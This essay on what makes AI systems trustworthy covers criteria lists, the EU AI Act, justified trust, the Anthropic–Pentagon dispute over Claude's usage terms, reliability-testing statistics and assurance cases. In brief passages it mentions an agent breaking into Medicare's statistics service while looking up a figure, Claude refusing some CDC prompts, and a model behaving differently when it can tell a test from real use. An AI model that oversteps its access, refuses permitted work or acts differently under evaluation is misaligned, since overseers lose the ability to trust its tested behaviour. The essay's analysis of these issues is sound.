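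The patients' records date from 2013 to 2015, so the study describes an algorithm of that time, not current products. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that requires health providers who receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

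### Whether the lists have a rationale

The algorithm would fail the fairness criterion in the EU guidelines or in NIST's framework. But a list of criteria does not explain why an unfair system should count as untrustworthy rather than just unfair. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, make this objection to such lists in general. They accept that fairness, accountability and transparency are valuable, but argue that nobody has explained why meeting such criteria makes an AI system, or the organisation that uses it, worthy of trust.

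In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) cite Karoline Reinhardt's criticism that AI ethics "overloads" the notion of trustworthiness until it covers anything people consider good. It is then unclear whether a system must satisfy every principle, or what its makers should do when two principles conflict. Kara adds that trustworthiness can become a checklist or a branding tool.

Duenser and Douglas also reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in AI. Of these, 108 discussed it in connection with transparency and explainability, and only 23 in connection with reliability and safety. The papers came from a collection on designing responsible AI, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The imbalance is still odd, because a radiologist would presumably want to know whether a scan reader finds tumours before asking for an explanation of its results.

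Purves and colleagues propose three features that would explain why items belong on the lists. On their account, a trustworthy AI system is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence of both. They take this from an account of trust in institutions because they regard an AI as part of the institution that uses it. The health algorithm was competent at predicting cost but did not respond to how sick people were, which matters most when a hospital is handing out care. Fairness belongs on the lists because an unfair system ignores morally important facts, and transparency belongs because it helps provide the evidence.

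This account improves on a bare list, but it has drawbacks. Somebody still has to decide which facts are morally important. The account also covers only systems that help to decide whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm. It would apply to software that scores loan applications but not to the agent that broke into Medicare's statistics service while looking up a spending figure, even though people want to know whether such an agent is trustworthy. The requirement of public evidence is also stricter than ISO's. If a vendor kept a sound trial secret but allowed hospitals to run their own, its scan reader could be trustworthy by ISO's standard but not by that of Purves and colleagues.

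Defenders of the lists can reply that a list does not need a theory to be useful. A pilot's checklist gathers things that have gone wrong before, and a fairness requirement can likewise warn a hospital that might otherwise buy a cost predictor. Simion and Kelp's account, which derives obligations from a system's function, may offer another rationale. The lists' practical use is a good reason to keep them, but a completed list does not prove that a system is trustworthy, because it covers only the problems its writers thought of.

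### Acceptable risk in the AI Act

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the Act treats trustworthiness as the acceptability of a system's risks. They consider this a simplistic idea of trust and accuse the EU of overselling what its regulation can achieve. An earlier version of the paper (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2022) warns that people's actual trust may not match the trustworthiness of the systems in use.

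Suppose a scan reader misses 5% of tumours overall, and a regulator accepts this because radiologists working alone miss more. If the reader misses 20% of tumours in women with dense breast tissue, one of those women could agree that the overall risk is acceptable and still have good reason not to trust it with her own scan.

Who judges trustworthiness also matters, because a developer assessing its own product has an obvious interest in finding the risks acceptable. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) explains that the draft Act would leave risk assessment to AI developers, who would therefore ultimately decide which AI was trustworthy. Laux and colleagues recommend a more participatory approach.

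No useful system is free of risk. Engineers also need a notion of acceptability, since Avižienis and colleagues' second definition of dependability relies on it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a paper that compared two proposals for the Act, one to reduce risks "as far as possible" and one to consider what is "reasonably" acceptable. The paper favoured the second as a better way to promote trustworthy AI without an excessive regulatory burden.

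That reply is convincing but incomplete, because it doesn't establish who the risk has to be acceptable to. The Act as passed partly addresses this. It requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. An outside body also has to assess some products, including many medical devices. But the makers of most other high-risk systems may still check their own compliance.

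### Evidence instead of more trust

According to *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, the AI Act promotes trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for human trust. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill would probably accept this, since she has long argued that policy should aim for trustworthiness, and for giving people evidence of it, rather than for more trust.

In a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, O'Neill argued that people need to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the untrustworthy. The investors who lost their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, did not need more trust. People can only decide whom to trust case by case. O'Neill might trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus, so she thinks opinion polls about trust in general are of little help. She advises institutions to be trustworthy first, and then to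 give people usable evidence that they are.

This affects how designers should judge explanations of AI systems. Duenser and Douglas found that many papers assume explanations "build trust", although the evidence is mixed and an explanation can mislead. A misleading explanation that reassures a radiologist succeeds if the aim is more trust, but it fails on O'Neill's view. On that view, a good explanation of a bad AI scan reader would make her trust it less.

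British policy has a similar aim, which it calls "justified trust". The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, used the term in its 2021 roadmap for AI assurance, which involves checking AI systems and reporting the results. The roadmap describes two problems for organisations: getting reliable evidence of whether a system is trustworthy, and communicating that evidence to others who depend on the system. A hospital might have run a sound trial but have no way to explain to a patient what the results mean for her. The government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) keeps the term and defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems.

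The British government also hopes that assurance will help companies sell AI and persuade people to adopt it. This can conflict with justified trust, because honest assurance will sometimes persuade people not to adopt a system. An assurance firm that depends on vendors for income may also hesitate to report unfavourable findings. A government roadmap of September 2025 therefore proposed steps to raise the quality of third-party assurers, including work towards a professional code of ethics.

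### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Evidence of how a system behaves helps little when the people involved disagree about what it should do. Since early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has been in such a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms allowed the Department to use Claude for purposes such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts must permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and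 Hegseth announced that he was designating it a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems.

Anthropic had two kinds of reason for refusing. One was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. This concerns whether the system would work as intended, and a better model could in principle resolve it. The other was that such uses could be wrong even if Claude performed them well. Anthropic argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that removing the limits would contradict the company's values.

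The Department held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026) defends this position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for military operations. The government is also accountable to voters and courts in a way that a supplier is not. Anthropic could reply that it stated its restrictions openly, so the Department was free to buy from someone else, and that it repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

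Anthropic and the Department both had an interest in what Claude did and some authority over it. If a model refused to choose targets without a human, it would be doing what Anthropic intended but not what the Department wanted. But the two restrictions were only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Department used Claude. Still, a developer's training also affects what a model will agree to do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

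Two courts have reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws. On 27 August the California court set aside a designation under a law about sabotage and subversion by an adversary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it. The only factor unique to Anthropic was that officials said they could not trust the company, because of its criticism and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She also noted that an under secretary had written to the company about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here", a day after the formal designation.

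On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law in that case defines risk more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not matter, because the Department would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape each of them through training. Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions that the government dislikes.

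ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. The Department feared that Claude would fail it by someone's choice, whereas engineers usually worry about accidental failure. The judges had also raised the engineers' concern at the hearing in May, where Judge Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Since that concern applies to any large AI model, the majority's argument must rest mainly on Anthropic's refusal of the contract term.

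Duenser and Douglas distinguish reliance on a technology from trust in its supplier, and the two require different evidence here. The Department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes into use, which gives them evidence about that model but much less about how Anthropic will train the next one. For that, the Department has to judge the company by its record and its written agreements.

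On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

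None of the four frameworks would resolve the underlying disagreement. The AI Act lets the provider define a system's intended purpose, which would favour Anthropic, but it is European law and does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Under ISO's definition, the stakeholders include Anthropic, the Department and the Americans whom the government might watch, but the definition gives no way to choose between conflicting expectations.

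## How much testing justifies a claim of reliability

A claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses involves two probabilities. The first is the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is a fact about how it performs in its setting, though nobody knows its exact value. The second is confidence, the probability an assessor assigns to the claim being true. Another month of failure-free tests may raise a hospital's confidence in such a claim about its scan reader from 90% to 95% without changing the pfd. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that safety standards usually set a level of reliability without stating how confident anyone must be that the system reaches it.

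### The number of failure-free tests

Suppose the hospital requires the scan reader to return a result within a minute on at least 99.9% of scans, which means a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of at most 0.001. A reader with a pfd of exactly 0.001 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 scans without a failure, so that result is weak evidence that a reader meets the requirement. The hospital needs a test long enough that an unacceptable reader would probably fail it.

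If p is the highest acceptable pfd and the uses are independent, a reader at that limit gets through n uses without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. For a confidence of C, this probability must be no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, the hospital needs 2,995 clean scans for 95% confidence and 4,603 for 99%. Dividing 3 by p for 95% confidence, or 4.6 by p for 99%, approximates the tables in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015). Claiming a p one-tenth as large therefore takes a test ten times as long.

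For a system that runs continuously with a constant failure rate λ, the same reasoning gives t ≥ −ln(1 − C) / λ, where t is the number of failure-free hours. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

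Requiring a test with no failures makes less sense when people expect a system to fail sometimes. To show that the scan reader misses at most 5% of tumours, the formula requires 59 tumours without a miss. A reader that misses 3% meets the specification, but it has only a 17% chance of finding all 59. A larger trial that allows some misses is fairer. A reader that missed 5% would miss about 50 tumours in 1,000, so 30 misses would be strong evidence that the true rate is lower.

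In classical statistics, the 95% means that a system with too high a pfd would have at most a 5% chance of passing, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains. It does not mean that a system that has passed is 95% likely to be good. Suppose vendors submit 1,000 readers, of which 20 never fail and 980 have a pfd just above 0.001. About 49 of the bad readers would get through 2,995 scans without failing, as would all 20 good ones, so 71% of the readers that passed would be bad.

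A Bayesian assessor takes this into account by starting with a prior, a probability distribution that describes her beliefs before the test, and updating it on the results. If her prior is flat, meaning she considers every pfd from 0 to 1 equally likely, her answer almost matches the formula's. After 4,602 clean uses, she can be 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.001.

If a system fails during the test and the fault is corrected, the assessor can restart the count or keep the failure in the record. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite an argument by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure and assume that the correction changed nothing. With a flat prior, an assessor who wants a 99% chance that the next 46 uses all succeed needs 4,602 uses without a failure, or 9,229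 uses in total if one fails.

### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if the tests are independent, their mix of inputs matches real use, the system stays the same and somebody notices every failure. For example, if the hospital notices only half of the reader's failures, a reader with a pfd of 0.001 has a 22% chance of appearing to pass all 2,995 tests, so the hospital's confidence is 78% instead of 95%.

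Ladkin gives an example of how a small difference in inputs can make operating records misleading. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The combination never appears in the maker's operating records, but a customer's equipment occasionally sends it, so the software fails repeatedly even though the customer's inputs match the records in every other respect. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but the program soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a jammer.

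Ladkin also considers a company that has records of about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use the system where the failure rate must be below one in ten million hours. The formula requires only 46 million hours at 99% confidence. But Ladkin thinks the claim is close to impossible to justify, because the exact sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown will probably never occur twice, so future use cannot match past use. This is too strict, because a random sample can support conclusions about inputs it does not contain, just as an opinion poll can support conclusions about people who were not interviewed. The company must still show that its records resemble a random sample of the new use. If the system had been running printers, for example, the records would not resemble a random sample of its use in a railway signal.

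Another problem is that test results may not be independent. Salako and Zhao use a model in which one success can make the next more likely. In the extreme case, a system that passes its first test passes all the others too. A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, and tests after the first would add no evidence of its reliability.

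Salako and Zhao show that even a small suspicion of such dependence can make a cautious assessor's confidence rise at first and then fall towards zero as clean tests accumulate. This is because a very long clean run is more likely if every test is easy or the program that marks the results is broken than if the tests are independent and the system is imperfect. If a hospital's test software reported a million correct scans in a row, the hospital should check the test software. The effect is much weaker if the assessor thinks the system may have no faults, since a perfect system would also explain the run.

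### Ultra-high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a limit of one failure per billion hours still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so such a strict limit is reasonable. They question whether anyone could know that a system meets it.

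They start with an assessor who has a flat prior on the failure rate λ. After t hours without a failure, the probability density she gives to each rate is t·e^(−λt), which favours low rates more strongly as t grows. A system with rate λ survives another s hours with probability e^(−λs). Averaging this over all the possible rates gives

chance of surviving s more hours = t / (t + s)

After any period without a failure, the chance of another failure-free period of the same length is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the assessor can give even odds on another 1,000, but only one chance in ten on another 9,000 and about one in 1,000 on another million. To give even odds on a billion hours, she would first have to watch the system run for a billion hours without a failure.

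Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They therefore also consider an assessor with an informed prior who, after 1,000 hours without a failure, gives the system a 50% chance of running a million more without one. In one such case, she must already have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test, so the test added only four percentage points to her confidence.

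Finding and correcting faults improves reliability less and less over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

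A system may therefore be ultra-reliable even if tests cannot justify the claim that it is. Trust in it would be well-grounded but, as far as testing goes, unjustified, like trust in the sound bridge that no engineer has inspected. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers who built such a system would not know they had succeeded until it had been in use for a very long time.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit this argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and maintain that its basic message is still valid. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that checks the results are correct. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of a nuclear reactor then proposed for Britain needed a pfd of one in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B,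 a British reactor of the 1990s.

Littlewood and Strigini also say that their work sets no universal lower limit on the pfd an assessor can justify, though it is often read as ruling out any claim below 0.0001 or 0.00001. How much an assessor can justify depends on the system and the evidence, so a program of a few lines is a different case from an air traffic control network.

One practical response is to lower the reliability required of the software. At Sizewell B, the original requirement for the software in the main protection system was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001. Bishop and colleagues report that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 0.001 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Regulators accepted the revised figure, and later tests on realistic demands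 supported it with high confidence.

### How doubt limits a claim

An assessor who is 95% confident in a claim still has to do something with the other 5%. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculate how much damage that remaining doubt can do. Suppose the assessor's doubt that the pfd is at or below y is x, so her confidence is 1 − x, and she is unwilling to say anything more. In the worst case consistent with this, the pfd is exactly y if the claim is true, and the system fails every time if it is false. Her probability that the system will fail on its next use is then

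(1 − x)·y + x·1 = x + y − xy

If she has a doubt of 0.05 about a pfd of 0.0001, the result is 0.05 + 0.0001 − 0.000005, or about 0.0501. This is about 500 times the pfd she claimed, and almost all of it comes from the doubt. If she claimed with the same doubt that the system never fails, the result would still be 0.05, so she would do better to reduce her doubt than to make the claim stronger.

Engineers sometimes reason that if they are very confident in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001, they can safely treat 0.001 as certain. Under the bound, a worst-case probability of 0.001 requires 99.91% confidence in the claim of 0.0001. A worst-case probability of 0.00001 requires more than 99.999%, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that any real expert would express such confidence or that others would believe it.

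Doubt about a claim matters even without the extreme assumption that the system always fails if the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety function. Nine were about 90% confident that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) was 0.01 or lower. Yet the average pfd implied by their beliefs was about 0.01, because the small chance of a much worse system raised the average. The other three experts were more doubtful and gave the system a very high failure rate.

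A few successful tests also rule out the most extreme case, since a system that always fails would fail the first one. The worst case is then a system that fails often enough to matter but could still have passed the tests. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 95% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005. They calculate that her worst-case probability of failure starts at about 0.05 and falls to 0.013 after one use without failure, 0.0023 after ten and 0.0009 after 50.

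The figure never falls below 0.0005, however many clean uses follow, because the assessor has given no reason to expect anything better. It can fall further if she thinks the system may have no faults. If her 95% confidence includes a 90% probability that the system has no faults, the figure after 1,000 clean uses is 0.000027.

### Evidence from design and proof

Aviation regulators approve aircraft without 340,000 years of testing. They rely largely on evidence of how carefully engineers wrote and checked the software, and they don't ask for its probability of failure. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that regulators set a very demanding goal but accept evidence that cannot show it has been met.

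Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of why the practice might nevertheless work. Careful checking supports the claim that the software has no faults of the relevant kind, which is different from the claim that it has a small but non-zero pfd. If q is the probability that the software is fault-free and p is its pfd if it is not, then

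chance of surviving n uses = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

The second part shrinks as n grows, but q stays the same. Suppose a type of aircraft makes 100 million flights. Software with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each flight would almost certainly fail at least once. But if an assessor is justified in being 99% confident that the software is fault-free, the chance that it never fails is at least 99%, however many flights there are.

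Passengers also want protection in case the software has faults, and about 1,000 test flights cannot provide it for the whole life of the fleet. Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators need confidence only in the next six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. If there are no failures in that time, that record supports a claim about the following six months, when the fleet is larger. This fits the way airlines introduce new aircraft, though it means the first passengers provide some of the evidence that protects later ones. Rushby and colleagues present this approach as a theory and propose experiments to test it.

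A high value of q is hard to justify, even with a good record. If a company's method has succeeded on all n earlier systems, and the assessor began with no view of how good the method was, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed on the next one. This is 91% after nine successes, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes, all on systems similar to the new one.

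A mathematical proof can be much stronger evidence, especially if a computer has checked it. But it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, so it would not reveal a wrong target for rare tumours or an image format that the description leaves out.

This approach mostly doesn't work for systems that learn from data. A protection system with a few simple functions might be perfect, but nobody expects a neural network to classify every scan correctly. An engineer may be able to prove that the program around the network always returns an answer within a minute, but the share of tumours the network finds still has to be measured in trials.

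### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior assigns a probability to every range of values the pfd might have, and few experts can defend that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs she can support, such as 90% confidence that the pfd is below 0.0001. She then calculates the least favourable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give after updating on the test results. The bound x + y − xy is the result in the simplest case, before any testing.

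This caution can require much more testing. In Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper, an assessor with a flat prior needs 4,602 clean uses for a 99% chance of success on the next 46. If she keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of pfd (below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000), she needs 46,861 clean uses, about ten times as many. With some other ranges, a single failure makes the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow.

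Conservative Bayesian inference can also reduce the testing needed when there is good evidence from elsewhere. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) observe that road tests alone would require an infeasible number of miles to show that self-driving cars rarely have accidents. They use the method to combine test results with what engineers know from the design. Littlewood and Strigini's argument still applies, because any confidence the tests don't supply must come from the prior. But the method lets critics see exactly which beliefs the claim rests on and ask for the evidence behind them.

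The method can also show when a record of failures lacks necessary detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned movements. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that one failure occurred, an assessor can regain her confidence after enough further successes, but if it records that the failure was a needless intervention, the worst-case calculation can reduce her confidence to zero permanently.

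Better information has this effect because the assessor has set a minimum for the total failure rate but none for each type of failure. Her beliefs therefore leave open the possibility that a good monitor would never intervene needlessly, and a single needless intervention then counts as proof that the monitor is bad. She can avoid this by justifying a minimum for each type, after which a finite number of successes is enough. The coarse log hid the problem, which made her claim look better supported than it was.

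### Updates and changing use in AI systems

These figures apply to one version of a system in one setting, and AI developers change their systems often. Suppose the hospital reads 10,000 scans a year and the vendor updates the scan reader every month, so each version handles about 830 scans. If all of them succeed, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that this version returns a result in time on about 99.6% of scans. To support its requirement of 99.9%, the hospital would need more than three months without an update, unless it could count results from earlier versions.

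When operating conditions change, engineers have tended either to count all the old evidence or to discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for an approach between the two. In their example, a self-driving car has driven through the winter without a failure and will now be used in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, because difficult conditions are rarer. She wants to claim that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 driving scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, her worst-case confidence in that claim is 84.4% if she ignores the winter evidence and 89.9% if she also counts 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios.

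Those 1,000 winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 new ones in the summer. This slightly reduces the summer testing needed, and further winter driving adds less and less. The numbers are illustrative, and the method requires a good reason to think that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. The example also assumes that the car's software stays the same.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies similar reasoning to a new version of a vehicle, if the assessor can say something about how its failure rate relates to the old version's. This is hard for a neural network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that carrying over data from earlier versions of learned components is probably infeasible, because engineers cannot explain how the models work. A better average also does not justify believing that a retrained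 scan reader is no worse, since the reader may have become worse at finding rare tumours.

General-purpose language models are also hard to test because their users decide what to ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives two reasons why tests miss failures that later occur in use. People may ask different questions from those in the test, and they ask far more questions than the test includes. The paper proposes forecasting rare failures from small tests, which could help with the difference in number. But a forecast from one set of questions does not cover questions of a different kind.

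*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the probability of failure. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), some language models never failed on certain types of question within the testing budget, which put an upper bound of 5.3 in a million on their failure probability. A service that answered 100 million such questions a day could still produce up to 530 wrong answers. Where models did fail, the errors often clustered at a few values in the questions, so a user whose work involved those values would see far more errors.

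Asking each question only once can also hide failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that one small model gave unsafe or otherwise faulty responses about 5.5% of the time, even at the setting meant to make its answers least random. A prompt that produces such responses at that rate has an 84% chance of producing none in three tries. Repeated tests also need varied prompts. The accelerated stress tests collected 9,000 responses from each model but used only 90 prompts, so they provide good evidence about those prompts but much weaker evidence about anything else people might ask.

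A developer could borrow the gradual approach from aviation by releasing a model to a few users, claiming only that it will probably work for the next few weeks, and widening access as use without failures accumulates. The developer would have to keep the model unchanged during this period and be able to detect failures. The model might also behave differently if it could tell a test from real use, and clean test results alone cannot rule this out. If the developer replaced the model, it would have to start again with a small release, unless it had good evidence that the new version was no worse at the tasks users actually give it.

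## How an assurance case justifies confidence in a system

In Holloway's thought experiment, Quinn is an oracle who is always right. He won't tell a regulator whether landing software is suitable for an aircraft, only whether it has Intent, Correctness and Innocuity, and that the regulator can approve it with confidence if it has all three. If Quinn says it does, approval is justified, even if the regulator knows nothing about how the engineers built the software or what the names of the properties mean.

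Without an oracle, the regulator has to establish separately that every product with the three properties deserves approval and that the landing software has those properties. A single bad product with all three would disprove the first claim, but the regulator can establish the second only from facts about the landing software. Holloway thinks that nobody can yet be certain that a product has the three properties, except perhaps for products too simple to be of practical use, so regulators still need to examine how the engineers worked.

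The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 on how to judge whether a product has the properties. It tried writing criteria for judging products directly and for judging a company's development process, but a European research project ran case studies and found deficiencies in both. The group then began to explore a third approach, the assurance case, in which the applicant gives an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that the product has the properties.

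An assurance case can also justify confidence in a system before it is tested. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, consider an assessor who is 95% confident, before any testing, that a system has no critical faults. If the system then runs for n hours without failing, she can expect about 10n more hours without a critical failure, far more than the test alone would justify. This expectation is justified only if she has a good reason for her initial 95% confidence.

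### A small case for the scan reader

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. The claims are statements about the system, its development or its surroundings. The evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument is a series of steps that lead from the evidence, through intermediate claims, to a top claim about the property that matters. Some claims are labelled as assumptions and accepted without support. Bloomfield and Rushby also require a written justification for each step, explaining why the higher claim follows from the claims or evidence below it.

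Suppose a hospital wants to claim that its scan reader flags at least 95% of tumours above the stated size in its own patients and on its own scanners. It could support this top claim with four others:

- The reader flags at least 95% of such tumours under the conditions of the trial. The evidence is that it flagged 970 of 1,000.
- The trial's patients and scanners resemble the hospital's. The evidence is a comparison of ages, tumour types and scanner models.
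- The trial counted the misses correctly. The evidence is that doctors followed every patient for two years, so that missed tumours had time to come to light.
- The hospital runs the version that the trial tested. The evidence is the vendor's release record and a check of the installed program.

The hospital also assumes that its mix of patients will not change much over the next year.

The case would look almost as convincing without the claim about resemblance, since a reader that did well in a trial will often do well elsewhere. But Bloomfield and Rushby require every step to be deductive, which means that the higher claim must be true if all the claims below it are. They argue that if the lower claims only strongly suggest the higher one, either the step is a fallacy or a claim is missing, and the gap may hide a danger. The case for the reader that flagged 97% of tumours in an honest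 trial and 80% at the radiologist's own hospital lacked the claim about resemblance.

Even when every step in the case is deductive, the conclusion is uncertain if the premises are. The hospital can't prove that its patients resemble those in the trial, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the premises of a case are only "reasonable or plausible". But because the steps are deductive, a critic who doubts the conclusion has to name the premise she doubts, so the hospital knows what to check.

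Bloomfield and Rushby also separate a claim about what people measured from a claim about what the measurement means. "The reader flagged 970 of 1,000 tumours" is a measured claim, and almost nobody will dispute it. "The reader flags at least 95% of tumours" is the useful claim, and it needs an argument. To judge how well a measurement supports a useful claim, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, suggest measures such as one due to the statistician I. J. Good:

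log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here P(E | C) is the probability of getting the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of getting it if C is false. A vendor's brochure will praise the reader whether or not it works well, so the two probabilities are about equal. Their ratio is then about 1 and its logarithm about 0, which makes the brochure worthless as evidence. A reader that flags 97% of tumours has about an even chance of flagging at least 970 of 1,000 in a trial, while one that flags 80% has practically no chance. The trial is therefore very strong evidence against an 80% reader, as long as the conditions are the same.

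### Defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, aims for "indefeasible" confidence, a standard they take from the theory of knowledge. Confidence is indefeasible if people have considered credible doubts and objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Some doubts can remain if people have identified them and shown that they are too minor to change it. Developers and assessors can also use the standard to decide when to stop.

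Indefeasibility is a stricter standard than ordinary justification. The radiologist who adopted CAD because of its early results was justified, but her confidence was not indefeasible, since later studies gave her good reason to change her mind.

A defeater is a doubt or objection that would undermine part of the argument if it were correct. Developers have usually spent months coming to believe that their system is safe, so they may not notice the weak points in their own case. Assurance 2.0 therefore makes the search for defeaters a separate task. Before a case is complete, its developers must either answer each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt and show that its risk is negligible.

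In the scan reader's case, a critic might object that the hospital's patients are older than those in the trial. The hospital could respond by running the reader on 300 tumours from its own records. If the reader flagged 288 of them, that would rule out a fall in its detection rate to 80%, at which it would have flagged about 240. The sample would be too small to establish a 95% rate without the trial, but it would answer the critic's objection.

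Another critic might attack the top claim. The doctors presumably wanted a reader that finds the dangerous tumours, and somebody turned this wish into a target of 95% for all tumours together. Bloomfield and Rushby call a step from a general claim to a precise one a concretion. The critic could point out that a reader can reach the target and still miss 40 of the 100 rare, fast-growing tumours, as in the earlier example. Better evidence for the 95% would not answer this objection, so the hospital would have to add a separate claim about these tumours and find evidence for it.

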